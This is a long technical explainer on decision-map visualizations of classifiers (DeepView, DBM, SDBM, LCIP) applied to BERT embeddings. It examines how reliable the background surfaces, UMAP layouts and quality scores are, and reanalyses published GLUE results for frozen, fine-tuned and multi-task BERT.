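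In every case these points formed a surface. The DBM and SDBM surfaces were smooth and passed some distance from some of the flowers. DeepView's surface was rougher and ran from flower to flower. All the surfaces crossed the true boundary roughly at right angles, and the map showed the boundary only along the line where they crossed.

The maps still reflected some general properties of the classifiers. Maps of classifiers with smooth true boundaries, such as the support vector machine, tended to look different from maps of those with jagged ones. But one species' region in the decision tree consisted of two separate blocks, and only DBM's map showed two. Wang and Telea repeated the test with a different layout method for DBM in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (2025), and DBM's map no longer showed the two blocks.

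Nobody can draw the surface in more than three dimensions, so Wang and Telea estimated its intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which a set of points varies. For each point, they took the 120 nearest neighbours and counted how many directions they needed to account for 95% of the variation among them. A flat sheet has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even if each point has many coordinates. They used five data sets of 5,000 items each: three artificial ones made of round clusters, one of smartphone motion readings and one of handwritten digits. They measured the intrinsic dimension of the original data, then that of the vectors they got by projecting the data to the plane and mapping it back through the inverse map.

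| Data | Numbers per item | Original data | After DeepView | After DBM | After SDBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 10 | 9.67 | 3.74 | 2.37 | 2.07 |
| Clusters | 30 | 26.05 | 3.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Clusters | 100 | 66.13 | 3.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Motion readings | 561 | 54.01 | 6.85 | 2.94 | 2.02 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 53.33 | 6.02 | 3.85 | 1.96 |

DeepView retained more of the variation than the other two methods but still lost most of it. Wang and Telea also applied the same measure to the vectors behind the coloured background, using 500 × 500 positions per map. The value was exactly 2 almost everywhere for DBM and SDBM, and averaged 2.20 for DeepView. Near some dots DeepView's value rose as high as 9, but it fell to nearly 2 when Wang and Telea sampled two such areas more finely. A crumpled two-dimensional surface would give the same pattern, since it appears to have more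 dimensions when sampled coarsely.

The estimates for the original data depend heavily on the method. When Wang and Telea counted every direction that accounts for at least 1% of the variation in their 2025 study, the estimate for the handwritten digits dropped from 53 to 20. The estimate for the background hardly changed, averaging 2.49 for DeepView. Neither study included text, but for DeepView on BERT the point follows from the weighted-average formula, which turns two coordinates smoothly into a vector and so can't produce more than a surface.

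Wang and Telea argue that this result was not obvious, because the image of a plane need not be two-dimensional. Mathematicians have known since 1890 that a continuous curve can pass through every point of a square, and similar constructions exist for surfaces and higher dimensions. An inverse map could in principle be folded in this way and cover far more of the space. Existing inverse maps were unlikely to do so because they consist of smooth pieces, but they are complicated enough that nobody knew how close they came. The same measurements can also be applied to future methods.

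The reply is correct, but DeepView's formula is so simple that the dimension was never really in doubt. The shape of the surface is a more useful finding, because nobody could have worked it out from the formula. A space-filling map would also have little practical use, because its colours could change at arbitrarily small scales and a grid of 10,000 positions would miss nearly all the changes.

For a BERT classifier with two categories, the true boundary typically has 767 dimensions. The line on the map shows where one surface crosses this boundary. Another surface through the same texts would cross it elsewhere and could give a line of a different shape.

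### Four bands from one flat boundary

An invented case, not taken from any of these papers, shows how misleading the line can be. Let each input have three numbers, and let the head predict "positive" if the third number is above zero and "negative" if it is below. The true boundary is a single flat plane. Suppose the inverse map assigns to the position (*u*, *v*) the vector

(*u*, *v*, sin(π*u*))

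for *u* from 0 to 4. This surface is shaped like corrugated iron and rises above the boundary and dips below it twice. The map therefore shows four vertical bands: positive from 0 to 1, negative from 1 to 2, positive from 2 to 3 and negative from 3 to 4.

The two positive bands on this map belong to one positive region of the classifier, though a reader would probably see two separate regions with a negative one between them. The third number is 1 at the centres of both bands, *u* = 0.5 and *u* = 2.5, and it stays 1 along the straight line between them, so the prediction doesn't change along that line. The negative band appears because the surface dips below this line between the two points. If the surface were (*u*, *v*, *u* − 2), the map of the same classifier would have two areas and one straight boundary.

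Similarly, in the iris experiment, logistic regression has a flat boundary, but DeepView's map showed a complicated one, with disconnected regions in places. Wang and Telea call such boundaries "clearly misleading". They add that a crumpled surface makes maps unstable, because a slight change in the classifier can greatly shift where the surface crosses the boundary.

### What this means for a fine-tuned BERT

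The fine-tuned classifiers of Roberts and colleagues have linear heads, so the invented case applies to them. If the map starts from the head's input vectors, the boundary between two categories is a 767-dimensional hyperplane, with one category on each side. The prediction stays the same along the straight line between any two vectors with the same predicted category. Every island, bay or second region on such a map therefore comes from the way the surface bends. This is also true of MNLI, because a linear head with three categories still gives each one a single connected region.

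A linear head has a further consequence, which neither Schulz and colleagues nor Roberts and colleagues mention. Write the difference between the positive and the negative score as *g*(*x*), a weighted sum of the 768 numbers plus a constant. Since the weights in the inverse map add up to 1,

*g*(*x*(*y*)) = Σ sᵢ(*y*) · *g*(θᵢ)

The score at a grid position is a weighted average of the scores at the anchors. Each anchor is a combination of the texts' CLS vectors, with coefficients that add up to 1, so its score is the same combination of the texts' scores. A program could colour the entire background from the positions of the dots and one score per text, without computing any 768-number vector for the grid. For a fine-tuned BERT, the background is thus a smoothed picture of the predictions for the mapped texts and contains no new information about how the head behaves between them.

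Unlike the classifier in Schulz and colleagues' toy example, a linear head can't learn an exception for a single point. If a small negative island surrounds one review on a map of a fine-tuned BERT, the encoder has given that review a CLS vector on the negative side of the flat boundary, and UMAP has placed it among reviews from the positive side. The review is worth reading, but the island comes from the encoder or the layout.

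With frozen BERT, by contrast, most heads have three layers, so their regions can be curved or truly disconnected. A map alone can't distinguish these from folds in the surface. A simple check is to run the head at closely spaced points along the straight line between two CLS vectors, one from each region, as DeepView does when it computes the discriminative distance. If the prediction stays the same, the regions are almost certainly connected. If it changes, a curved route might still connect them. A fine-tuned BERT also needs this check if the map starts before the pooling layer, whose tanh functions can bend the boundary.

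### Other ways to build the background

DBM starts from an ordinary UMAP or t-SNE layout and uses NNInv as its inverse map. Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues (2021), in *UnProjection*, describe NNInv as a neural network with four hidden layers that learns to turn a position on the plane back into the original vector. It works with any layout, so it could also learn to return CLS vectors scaled to between 0 and 1. But it may need more texts than a typical BERT map has, since Espadoto and colleagues tuned it on 5,250 to 42,000 examples.

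SDBM gives smoother maps than DBM but works only with its own layout. In both methods the surface depends only on the data, so the maps of two classifiers trained on the same inputs show the same slice of the space. DeepView's surface changes with the classifier whenever lambda is below 1, so a difference between the boundaries on two DeepView maps may come from the classifiers or from the surfaces.

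Wang and Telea prefer smooth surfaces overall, so they advise against DeepView. But they also found that the smoother methods, DBM and SDBM, reproduced the original vectors less accurately after the round trip than DeepView did on all five data sets. For the handwritten digits, the mean squared error was 0.029 for DeepView, 0.037 for DBM and 0.053 for SDBM. DeepView therefore has an advantage for someone who mainly wants to know how the classifier treats the mapped texts and their close surroundings, while a smoother method is safer for judging the shape of a boundary.

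A gradient map helps with either by shading each position according to how far the corresponding vector moves when the position shifts by one pixel. On DeepView's maps, Wang and Telea found thin lines of rapid change between the dots, which suggests that the surface is made of flat facets joined at sharp creases. A colour boundary that follows one of these creases is not very reliable.

None of these methods is designed to place its surface near the decision boundary, arguably the most interesting part of a classifier. *DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) partly does this. It maps an image classifier at each stage of training. Like the BERT version of DeepView, it starts from the vectors inside the network, 512 numbers per image, and uses only the last part of the network to colour the plane. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, provides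 both the layout and the inverse map.

To include the boundary, Yang and colleagues blend two images from different predicted categories and adjust the proportions until the classifier's two highest scores are nearly equal. They add these blends to the data and train the layout to keep each image close to the same boundary points as in the original space. The reconstruction also prioritises whichever of the 512 numbers most affect the two highest scores. For BERT, one would have to blend CLS vectors instead of sentences.

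DeepVisualInsight took 17 to 20 seconds to map 1,000 images, while DeepView took 8 to 22 minutes. Yang and colleagues also report that DeepView often failed to preserve predictions when images were mapped to two dimensions and back, which conflicts with the near-perfect agreement Schulz and colleagues found at their mapped images. The difference in speed matters less for BERT maps at λ = 1, where DeepView can skip its slowest calculation. DeepVisualInsight's background is still a surface, because its inverse map also starts from two coordinates.

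The most direct way to address the surface problem is to let the user move the surface. In *LCIP*, Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) train a network to summarise in 16 numbers what the layout loses about each item. The inverse map then uses the position on the plane and these 16 numbers. For a position without a dot, the method estimates the numbers from nearby items.

The user picks a source position on the map and a target item from the data, and a slider pulls the surface at the source towards the target. A second slider sets how far the effect spreads. With the first slider at zero, the surface is fixed, as in the other methods. When Wang and colleagues combined the surfaces from 50 slider settings, the intrinsic dimension rose from about 2 to about 3. Each map still shows one surface, but the user can move it through the space and watch the boundary change. In their demonstration with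 a neural network that sorts three-dimensional points into six categories, pulling the surface towards a chosen point and then pushing it away revealed predictions that the fixed map had left out.

Wang and colleagues tested the controls mainly on pictures of animals, where moving the slider made a dog smile or turned a cat's head. They note that the controls would be less intuitive for abstract vectors, and CLS vectors are abstract. A user could pull a BERT map towards a sarcastic review and see whether the surrounding colours change, but couldn't tell what the vectors along the way represent.

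## Checking whether a map can be trusted

A finished map can be wrong in its layout or in its background. UMAP may place texts side by side that the classifier treats differently, and the inverse map may lead to a background colour that doesn't match the classifier's prediction. Schulz and colleagues check for both problems with three scores that compare the map with the classifier's predictions. These scores don't use the true labels, so a faithful map of a bad classifier can still score 100%.

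### Three scores

Q_kNN tests the layout. For each dot, a program finds the five nearest dots on the plane and the category the classifier predicts for most of them. The dot counts as correct if the classifier predicts that category for it too. For example, a review with a positive prediction is correct if at least three of its five neighbours also have positive predictions. Schulz and colleagues report the share of correct dots in their image experiments, so higher values are better, while Roberts and colleagues report the share of wrong dots in their BERT experiments, so lower values are better.

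Q_data tests whether the background at each text's dot matches the category the classifier predicts from the text's actual CLS vector. To find the background category, the program uses the inverse map to turn the dot's position into a vector, then runs the classifier on that vector. Q_not-data is the same comparison for texts that the program did not use to fit the inverse map. Schulz and colleagues used 70% of the items for fitting and held out the rest.

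CIFAR-10 is a set of photographs in ten categories. With plain UMAP, which used Euclidean distances between the images, Q_kNN was 18.3%, not far above the roughly 10% a random layout would give. With the discriminative distance, it was 96.3%. The background matched the network's prediction for 99.5% of the fitted images and 83.3% of the held-out ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it matched for 98.6% of the fitted images and 95.0% of the held-out ones.

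A 70/30 split of the 300 photographs gives 210 fitted and 90 held-out images, and the percentages match 209 out of 210 (99.5%) and 75 out of 90 (83.3%). If that is how the figures arose, the background was wrong for one fitted photograph and 15 held-out ones. With only 90 held-out photographs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the held-out score is about 74% to 90%.

Q_not-data is the more informative of the two background scores. DeepView fits its inverse map to return each dot to its own CLS vector, so if the fit is exact, Q_data is 100% even for dots scattered at random. A low Q_data can reveal numerical problems or overlapping dots, but a high Q_data is weak evidence that the map is good.

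Even Q_not-data barely tests the empty space between clusters, where a reader is likely to look for the decision boundary. The score is computed on held-out texts, which come from the same collection as the others, so most of their dots fall inside the existing clusters. Schulz and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a measure of accuracy in areas without data.

### High scores that mean little

When λ is small, Q_kNN is close to circular, because UMAP arranges the texts by the same predictions that the score tests. A head with random weights would split a set of reviews arbitrarily and could still get a nearly perfect map at λ = 0. The frozen MNLI classifier comes fairly close to this case. It got only 47% of the examples right, yet its neighbour error at λ = 0 was 3.2%.

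The rise from 18.3% to 96.3% on CIFAR-10 is partly circular too, because Schulz and colleagues included the network's predictions in the distance there (λ = 0.65). The rise confirms that the discriminative distance arranges images by what the network predicts, as intended, but it isn't independent evidence that the images form ten groups.

A fairer test would score the layout with information that DeepView didn't use to build it. For frozen BERT, one could train a second head, from a different random start, on the same CLS vectors and compute Q_kNN with its predictions. If Q_kNN stayed high, the layout would reflect something in the vectors that both heads rely on. One could also use the true labels, but then a low score could come from either the map or the classifier.

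A head that always predicts the same category gets a perfect Q_kNN at every value of lambda, because any five neighbours have the same predicted category. The background has a single colour, so both background scores are also perfect.

This probably happened with frozen BERT on MRPC, where the classifier must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Roberts and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.68 and an F1 score of 0.41 for this classifier. They also report no neighbour or background errors at any lambda from 0 to 1. In MRPC's validation set, 68.4% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a head that always predicts "paraphrase" has an accuracy of 0.68.

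The F1 score is also consistent with a head that always predicts "paraphrase". F1 combines precision (the share of a category's predictions that are right) and recall (the share of its members that the classifier finds) as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). Such a head has a precision of 0.684 and a recall of 1 for that category, which gives an F1 of 0.81. The other category gets 0 because the head never predicts it. The average of the two scores is 0.41.

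This remains an inference, since Roberts and colleagues don't list the individual predictions. They say they averaged the frozen results only over datasets where the classifier did better than random. Their average neighbour error of 27% at λ = 1 can't be reproduced with MRPC included, so they seem to have excluded it. Someone who saw only this map's scores would have no reason to suspect a problem.

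Less extreme imbalance also inflates Q_kNN. If a head predicts "positive" for 90% of the texts, randomly scattered dots score about 89%, because nearly every group of five neighbours has a positive majority. A Q_kNN of 95% on that map is therefore a modest result. The score can also be this high when many texts in the smaller category are misplaced. On a map of 250 texts, 25 would have a negative prediction. If UMAP scattered 12 of those among the positive ones, the total error would still be only 4.8%.

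### How precise the BERT scores are

The neighbour errors that Roberts and colleagues report are multiples of 0.004, or one text in 250. Their background errors, such as 0.013, 0.027, 0.107 and 0.4, are multiples of 1/75, which suggests that they computed the background score on 75 texts and that an error of 0.013 corresponds to a single text.

Roberts and colleagues call this score Q_data and don't specify whether the 75 texts were held out. Two details suggest that they were. Seventy-five is 30% of 250, the same share that Schulz and colleagues held out. The background error for frozen BERT on SST2 also reached 40% at λ = 1, which would be strange for texts that the inverse map was fitted to reproduce. Confirming this would require the code that produced the figures. If the texts were held out, the published figures are really Q_not-data, and the low errors for fine-tuned BERT are more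 impressive than the label Q_data suggests.

In either case, small differences between the figures mean very little. For fine-tuned BERT on RTE, the smallest of the inference datasets, the background error was 0.027 at λ = 0, zero at the next three values, and 0.013 at 0.8 and 1. These differences amount to only one or two texts out of 75. Even zero errors in 75 texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%.

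### Testing the empty parts of the background

*Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* (Wang, Machado and Telea, 2023) proposes scores that also cover positions without a dot, and uses them to compare DeepView with DBM and SDBM, the two methods that train neural networks as inverse maps. The comparison is also a chapter of Wang's doctoral thesis, *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models* (2025).

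To compute several of the scores, the program turns a background position into a vector, places that vector on the plane as if it were a new item, and turns the new position back into a vector. If the classifier predicts different classes for the two vectors, the colour at the original position is unreliable.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | Share of items that the classifier gets right |
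| Map accuracy | Share of items whose dot lies on the colour of their true category |
| Data consistency | The same comparison as Q_data, for training and test items separately |
| Map consistency | Share of background positions that keep their category after one round trip |
| Class stability | How many of up to ten round trips a position survives before its category changes, on average |
| Average gradient | How far the vector moves when the position shifts by one pixel, on average |

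Map accuracy mixes the map's errors with the classifier's, so it is easy to misread. If a classifier gets 80% of the items right and the background matches all its predictions, map accuracy is only 80%. The consistency scores avoid this problem. In one of Wang's tests, a neural network called TabNet classified the clothing images badly, but DBM's map of it had fairly high consistency, meaning it represented TabNet's predictions reasonably faithfully.

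The comparison covered one artificial dataset and four real ones: smartphone motion readings, handwritten digits, clothing images and Reuters news reports. The classifiers were logistic regression, a random forest, a small neural network and a support vector machine. DeepView failed to run with the support vector machine on the real data.

No method scored best on every dataset. DBM had the best scores on the digits, and SDBM had the best on the clothing images. SDBM and DeepView scored about the same on the motion readings. DeepView did best on the Reuters reports, where DBM failed to produce a usable map.

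That is encouraging for text, but the Reuters vectors had little in common with CLS vectors. Each vector contained 5,000 TF-IDF word weights, which are higher for words that are frequent in the report and rare in the rest of the collection. These vectors ignore word order and consist mostly of zeros. Reuters was also the only text dataset in the comparison, so DeepView's advantage there may come from the very high number of dimensions rather than from anything about language.

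On the clothing images, DeepView was comparable to SDBM at the data points but scored much lower on map consistency and class stability. A map with a good Q_data can therefore still be unreliable in areas without data points. DeepView's scores also fell more between training and test items than those of the other two methods, which is consistent with the drop from 99.5% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10. All three methods had many unstable positions along their decision boundaries, where readers most want to rely on the colours.

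The thesis also includes maps that show where the errors are, including one that colours each position by the distance from its vector to the nearest training item. On DBM's map of the motion readings, a whole region without dots was very far from any real data. The same kind of map takes little computation for BERT, since 250 texts and a grid of 100 by 100 positions require 2.5 million cosine distances. A program can then grey out every position whose vector is unlike any real CLS vector.

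Another map shows how far each position's vector is from the true decision boundary in the original space. Wang estimated this distance with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an input that changes its predicted category. DeepView and SDBM represented these distances better than DBM did. For a BERT classifier with a linear head and two categories, a user can calculate the distance without a search by dividing the difference between the two categories' scores by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The user can then quickly check whether a text near the boundary on the map is also near the true boundary.

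DeepView was much slower than its competitors and produced the least smooth backgrounds. SDBM's average training time stayed below ten seconds in every test, while DeepView with a support vector machine took more than 2.7 hours for 5,000 items with 500 numbers each. DeepView also couldn't draw backgrounds finer than 150 by 150 positions on the test computer. Wang concludes that DeepView is not practical for real datasets, but this is too harsh for BERT maps of only 250 texts.

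Wang, Machado and Telea used these results to write rules for choosing a method. They recommend DBM for anyone who already has a preferred layout. For everyone else, they rule out DeepView if the dataset is large and speed matters, or if the user needs smooth boundaries. Among the remaining combinations of classifier and method, they recommend choosing the one with the best classifier accuracy, map accuracy and data consistency, then looking at the local maps.

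These rules are weakest at the final choice, which depends on scores at the data points. Wang leaves out the round-trip scores because some layout methods, such as t-SNE, can't place new items. UMAP can, so anyone who uses it should calculate the round-trip scores.

### Gaps that UMAP creates

None of these scores shows whether a gap between two clusters is real. Suppose the classifier predicts "positive" for 120 reviews and UMAP splits them into ten separate clusters. Q_kNN will be perfect for those reviews, even if they form one continuous group in the original space. Researchers have not agreed on how to assess a UMAP layout, and many still judge it by eye.

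A small calculation shows how a false gap can arise. Suppose a finished layout has two tight clusters, 6 units apart, and someone adds a review whose CLS vector is equally close to both. Both clusters are its nearest neighbours, so it has a link strength of 1 to each. If the constants *a* and *b* are 1 and each cluster counts as a single dot, the mismatch at a distance *r* from one cluster, on the line between them, is

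ln(1 + *r*²) + ln(1 + (6 − *r*)²)

Along the line between the clusters, the mismatch is highest at the midpoint (*r* = 3), where it is 4.61, and lowest at a distance of 0.17 from either cluster, where it is 3.58. A review that lies exactly between the clusters in the original space therefore lands almost on top of one of them, leaving the gap on the plane empty.

When a review lies between two clusters, which one it joins on the map depends on UMAP's random starting position, so its dot can change sides from one run to the next. A tiny change to the CLS vector could have the same effect. Many such reviews would probably pull the clusters together and close the gap. The distortion is worst when there are only a few, and those are often the borderline texts that users of a decision map hope to find.

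Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, warn that UMAP and t-SNE can introduce misleading visual artifacts. They also find that many earlier works misinterpreted such plots as flattened versions of a smooth surface on which the data lie.

Liu and colleagues trace the misuse to a missing definition, since UMAP and t-SNE position a particular set of points without defining a map that exists independently of that set. Their framework, LOO-map, uses the leave-one-out principle to extend the layout to every possible input. The calculation with the added review uses the same idea, keeping the other dots fixed and working out where one more would go. Once every input has a position, one can check whether a small change in the input moves its dot slightly or makes it jump.

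### A procedure for a finished map

The following checks take little time for a map of a few hundred texts. Anyone who publishes a map should report the results of these checks with it.

1. **Count the predicted categories.** The share of the most common one is the baseline that Q_kNN has to beat. If it is 90% and Q_kNN is 95%, the layout has removed only half of the possible error. Calculate the error for each predicted category separately, so that a large category can't hide a small one. If the head predicts only one category, no score for the map means anything.

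2. **Vary lambda.** Start at 1 and then try at least two smaller values with the same texts and seed. If Q_kNN jumps as soon as predictions enter the distance, the clusters owe much of their separation to the discriminative term.

3. **Use several seeds.** Five runs are enough to expose the least stable features. To compare two runs, find each text's *k* nearest neighbours on both maps and calculate the share that they have in common. Roberts and colleagues use this measure, Q_NN(*k*), to compare maps of different models. It needs a correction for chance, because two random layouts of 250 texts share about 2% of their five nearest neighbours and about half of their 125 nearest. Subtracting this baseline gives a score called LCMC. The overlap between seeds is also a useful yardstick for comparisons between models, since two maps of different models can hardly be expected to agree more than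 two maps of the same one.

4. **Test the background on held-out texts.** Leave out about 30% of the texts when fitting the inverse map, and report the number of errors as well as the percentage. For the empty areas, add the round-trip test and the distance to the nearest CLS vector. It also helps to colour the same layout with a second inverse map, which the DeepView software allows. Even a crude one will do, such as giving each position the CLS vector of the nearest dot. An island of colour that disappears with the crude version has no mapped text to support it.

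5. **Return to the original space.** Calculate Q_kNN directly from the CLS vectors, with cosine distance and no layout at all. If neighbours agree in 768 dimensions but not on the plane, UMAP has lost the structure. If they agree only on the plane, the discriminative distance has probably supplied it. Roberts and colleagues did a related check for SST2. After comparing the neighbourhoods of different models on their maps, they repeated the comparison with the original vectors and got similar curves. For a gap between two clusters, look for texts whose nearest neighbours in the original space come from both sides. If there are several, the gap is at least partly a product of the layout.

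## What the maps show about frozen, fine-tuned and multi-task BERT

Roberts and colleagues used DeepView to study how training changes BERT's CLS vectors. For each combination of the seven GLUE tasks and three kinds of training, they mapped 250 held-out texts at six values of lambda, making 126 maps. They also used maps to look for tasks that help each other and to measure how similar two models are.

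### Seven tasks, three ways of training

All the classifiers start from the same version of BERT-base, which ignores capitalization. Fine-tuning took three passes over each of the four large datasets and five over each of the three small ones. Multi-task training took three passes over all seven datasets.

The neighbour error in the table is Q_kNN, expressed as the share of dots that are wrong, so lower is better. The accuracies are for frozen, fine-tuned and multi-task BERT, in that order.

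| Task | Accuracy (%) | Neighbour error, frozen, λ = 1 | Frozen, λ = 0.8 | Fine-tuned, λ = 1 | Multi-task, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 80 / 92 / 91 | 36.8% | 0% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| QQP (same question?) | 70 / 88 / 90 | 28.0% | 0% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 70 / 91 / 90 | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% |
| MNLI (inference, three categories) | 47 / 84 / 83 | 32.8% | 8.8% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
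| RTE (inference, two categories) | 56 / 68 / 76 | 3.2% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| CoLA (grammatical?) | 74 / 81 / 80 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| MRPC (same meaning?) | 68 / 84 / 84 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

The frozen classifiers did worst on every task, possibly in part because of the training settings. Roberts and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 throughout. A rate this small suits an encoder that needs only slight adjustment, but a new head starts from random weights and needs larger changes. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs, so five passes in batches of 16 give the head fewer than 1,200 small updates. That may be why the frozen MRPC classifier apparently always predicted "paraphrase". The frozen accuracies are probably best read as a lower limit on what a classifier could achieve with BERT's original vectors.

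### How much of the space the categories take up

For frozen BERT, the average neighbour error is 27% at λ = 1 and 2% at λ = 0.8, and stays at 1 or 2% for all smaller values. The background error falls similarly, from 31% to 3%. For fine-tuned and multi-task BERT, neither average exceeds 2% at any λ.

Only the figures at λ = 1 are independent of the predictions, so the important comparison is between 27% for the frozen encoder and 1 to 2% for the trained encoders.

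A head can be right most of the time even when neighbouring vectors look unrelated. Suppose each of the 768 numbers in a CLS vector varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and only one of them depends on sentiment, averaging +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. A head that reads only this number classifies 84% of the reviews correctly. But the squared straight-line distance between two reviews averages 1,536 if they belong to the same category and 1,540 if they don't, and it varies from pair to pair by about 78. The difference of 4 is so small compared with that variation that a review's nearest neighbours are hardly more likely to share its category than any other reviews.

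Now suppose training moves the two averages to +20 and −20. The distance within a category is still 1,536, but the distance between categories rises to 3,136, and practically all of a review's nearest neighbours share its category. Real CLS vectors are more complicated because their numbers vary together, but the maps are consistent with the same explanation. Frozen BERT's vectors contain the category, but it contributes little to the distances between them until fine-tuning makes it the dominant factor.

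Roberts and colleagues write that the categories look randomly arranged on their frozen SST2 map at λ = 1. Whether the neighbour error of 36.8% supports this depends on how often the head predicted each category. If it predicted both equally often, a random layout would give an error of 50%, so the frozen vectors would have some structure. But a classifier with 80% accuracy on balanced data could predict one category up to 70% of the time, and a random layout would then give 37%. On QNLI, the same reasoning gives a random layout an error of at least 23%, well above the 10.4% on the map, so frozen BERT does keep some QNLI examples with the same prediction together without the discriminative distance.

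The average of 27% also depends on which tasks it includes. It matches the average of SST2, QQP, QNLI and MNLI alone, and drops to 22% when CoLA is included. Leaving out CoLA as no better than chance is hard to justify, because the frozen CoLA classifier had a Matthews correlation of 0.37, while random or constant predictions get 0.

CoLA's two error rates are also hard to reconcile. About 69% of its validation sentences are acceptable, so an accuracy of 74% with that correlation implies that the head classified roughly a quarter of the sentences as unacceptable. A neighbour error of 1.2% would then mean that frozen BERT already separates the two predicted classes, contrary to the general pattern. Yet the map's background was wrong for 13% of the tested sentences at λ = 1. Explaining the discrepancy would require seeing the map or repeating the experiment.

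Most frozen classifiers also had a three-layer head, which could draw a more irregular boundary than a single layer and so produce more disagreement between neighbours. The MNLI result is evidence against this explanation, because the frozen head there had only one layer and the error was still 33%. A cleaner experiment would train the same kind of head on every encoder.

### Tidy maps of wrong predictions

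The fine-tuned RTE classifier misclassifies almost one pair in three, but its neighbour error is only 3.6%. Fine-tuning has sorted the pairs into two groups but put many of them in the wrong group.

Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025), in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, studied this problem with texts on which people disagree. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a later variant of BERT, to detect offensive tweets. Five people had labelled each tweet, and the majority label counted as correct. They grouped the test tweets by whether five, four or three annotators agreed.

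The study analysed the CLS vectors with Mapper, a method that produces a graph instead of a layout. Mapper first computes one number for each text, such as the length of its vector, and divides the range of that number into overlapping intervals (here, 40). It then clusters the texts within each interval by their distances in the original 1,024-dimensional space and links clusters that share texts. Clusters linked directly or through other clusters form a region.

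| Annotators who agreed | Regions at least 90% pure by predicted label | Regions at least 90% pure by true label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 99.5% | 81.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 98.0% | 54.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 98.0% | 31.5% |

The model's predictions are equally orderly for clear and disputed tweets, but the true labels are far more mixed for the disputed ones. Small regions are more likely to be pure, so the 98% is not a precise measure of how well the model separates its predictions. The drop in the last column is harder to explain by region size, because both columns use the same regions. A map of this classifier coloured by prediction would have looked equally convincing for all three groups. Readers of a decision map should therefore compare the dots' true labels with the background before taking clean regions as a sign of a good classifier.

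### Does RTE benefit from MNLI?

Although the multi-task encoder feeds seven heads, each dataset's map is as orderly as that of a model trained on that dataset alone. To see how the encoder arranges the seven datasets relative to each other, Roberts and colleagues built a classifier that predicts which dataset a text comes from by a vote among the five nearest CLS vectors. They mapped this classifier with DeepView, so the categories on the map are the datasets.

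Most of the datasets occupy separate areas of the map, although nobody trained the encoder to tell them apart. The main exception is RTE and MNLI, whose areas partly merge, especially in the background. A confusion matrix of the same classifier, which counts how often it mistakes one dataset for another, also shows the most errors for this pair.

Both datasets consist of sentence pairs in which the first may or may not imply the second, so the overlap isn't surprising. But the multi-task model was also more accurate on RTE than the model fine-tuned on RTE, at 76% versus 68%. The overlap and the difference in accuracy suggested that training on MNLI helps with RTE. To test this, Roberts and colleagues took the encoder fine-tuned on MNLI, removed its head, froze it and trained a new head for RTE. Accuracy was again 76%.

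The most direct comparison for this result is arguably ordinary frozen BERT, where the head is also the only part that learns the task. That classifier got 56%, so replacing the original encoder with the MNLI one added 20 percentage points. This is probably because MNLI distinguishes implication, contradiction and neither, while RTE only distinguishes implication from everything else. If the encoder already separates MNLI's three categories, the new head only has to merge contradiction and neither.

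RTE's validation set has only 277 pairs, so the gain from 68% to 76% amounts to about 22 pairs and would be modest evidence by itself. But it agrees with earlier work. In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on MNLI before fine-tuning it on RTE. This raised accuracy on RTE's validation set from 70.0% to 83.4%. They used the same set to pick the best of 20 runs for each figure, which inflates both, but accuracy on the separate test set still rose by 10 points. They also cite a footnote in the original BERT paper that mentions large improvements on RTE from training with MNLI.

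Their results include comparisons that the map experiment lacks. SNLI, another inference dataset, raised RTE accuracy to 80.1%, and QQP, which is about duplicate questions, raised it to 74.7%. Training BERT to spot sentences with swapped words lowered it to 59.6%. MNLI lowered the CoLA score from 62.1 to 59.8. So the benefit depends on the pair of tasks, and some of it can come from tasks that have little to do with inference.

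Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found a geometric reason for such effects. One of their tasks was labelling the function of prepositions. They fine-tuned BERT-base on a different task, froze it and measured the distance from each of the 40 function labels to its closest neighbour. Fine-tuning on a related task, the semantic role of prepositions, increased this distance for 27 labels and reduced it for 13, and accuracy on function rose from 87.8% to 88.5%. Fine-tuning on parts of speech reduced the distance for all 40, and accuracy fell to 83.2%. Part-of-speech tagging requires every preposition to have the same label, so fine-tuning on it moves prepositions with different functions closer together.

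This suggests measuring how far apart the MNLI encoder places RTE's two categories, which would be a more direct test than checking whether the two datasets overlap. Two datasets can lie in the same area because their texts have similar topics or formats, even if training on one does nothing for the other. Roberts and colleagues don't report whether RTE and MNLI already overlap in frozen BERT. If the two datasets do overlap there, their overlap on the multi-task map is mostly due to format.

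The map contributed the idea for an experiment, which could also have come from the confusion matrix without dimension reduction. The matrix isn't an independent check on the map, since both depict the same nearest-neighbour classifier. But a map lets a reader select the RTE pairs in the MNLI area and look at what they have in common, which a table of counts doesn't allow.

### Comparing two models by their neighbours

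Positions on two UMAP layouts aren't comparable, but neighbourhoods are. Roberts and colleagues therefore compare models with Q_NN, the share of neighbours that two maps have in common. If A_k(i) and B_k(i) are the *k* nearest neighbours of text *i* on the two maps, then for *n* texts

Q_NN(k) = (1/(n·k)) · Σ |A_k(i) ∩ B_k(i)|

Two unrelated layouts have a Q_NN of *k*/(*n* − 1), the baseline that LCMC subtracts. The area under the Q_NN curve (AUC) is the average of Q_NN over all *k*, which is about 0.5 for unrelated layouts and 1 for identical neighbourhoods. Q_local is the average only up to K_max, the *k* at which LCMC is highest, so it reflects only the closer neighbours.

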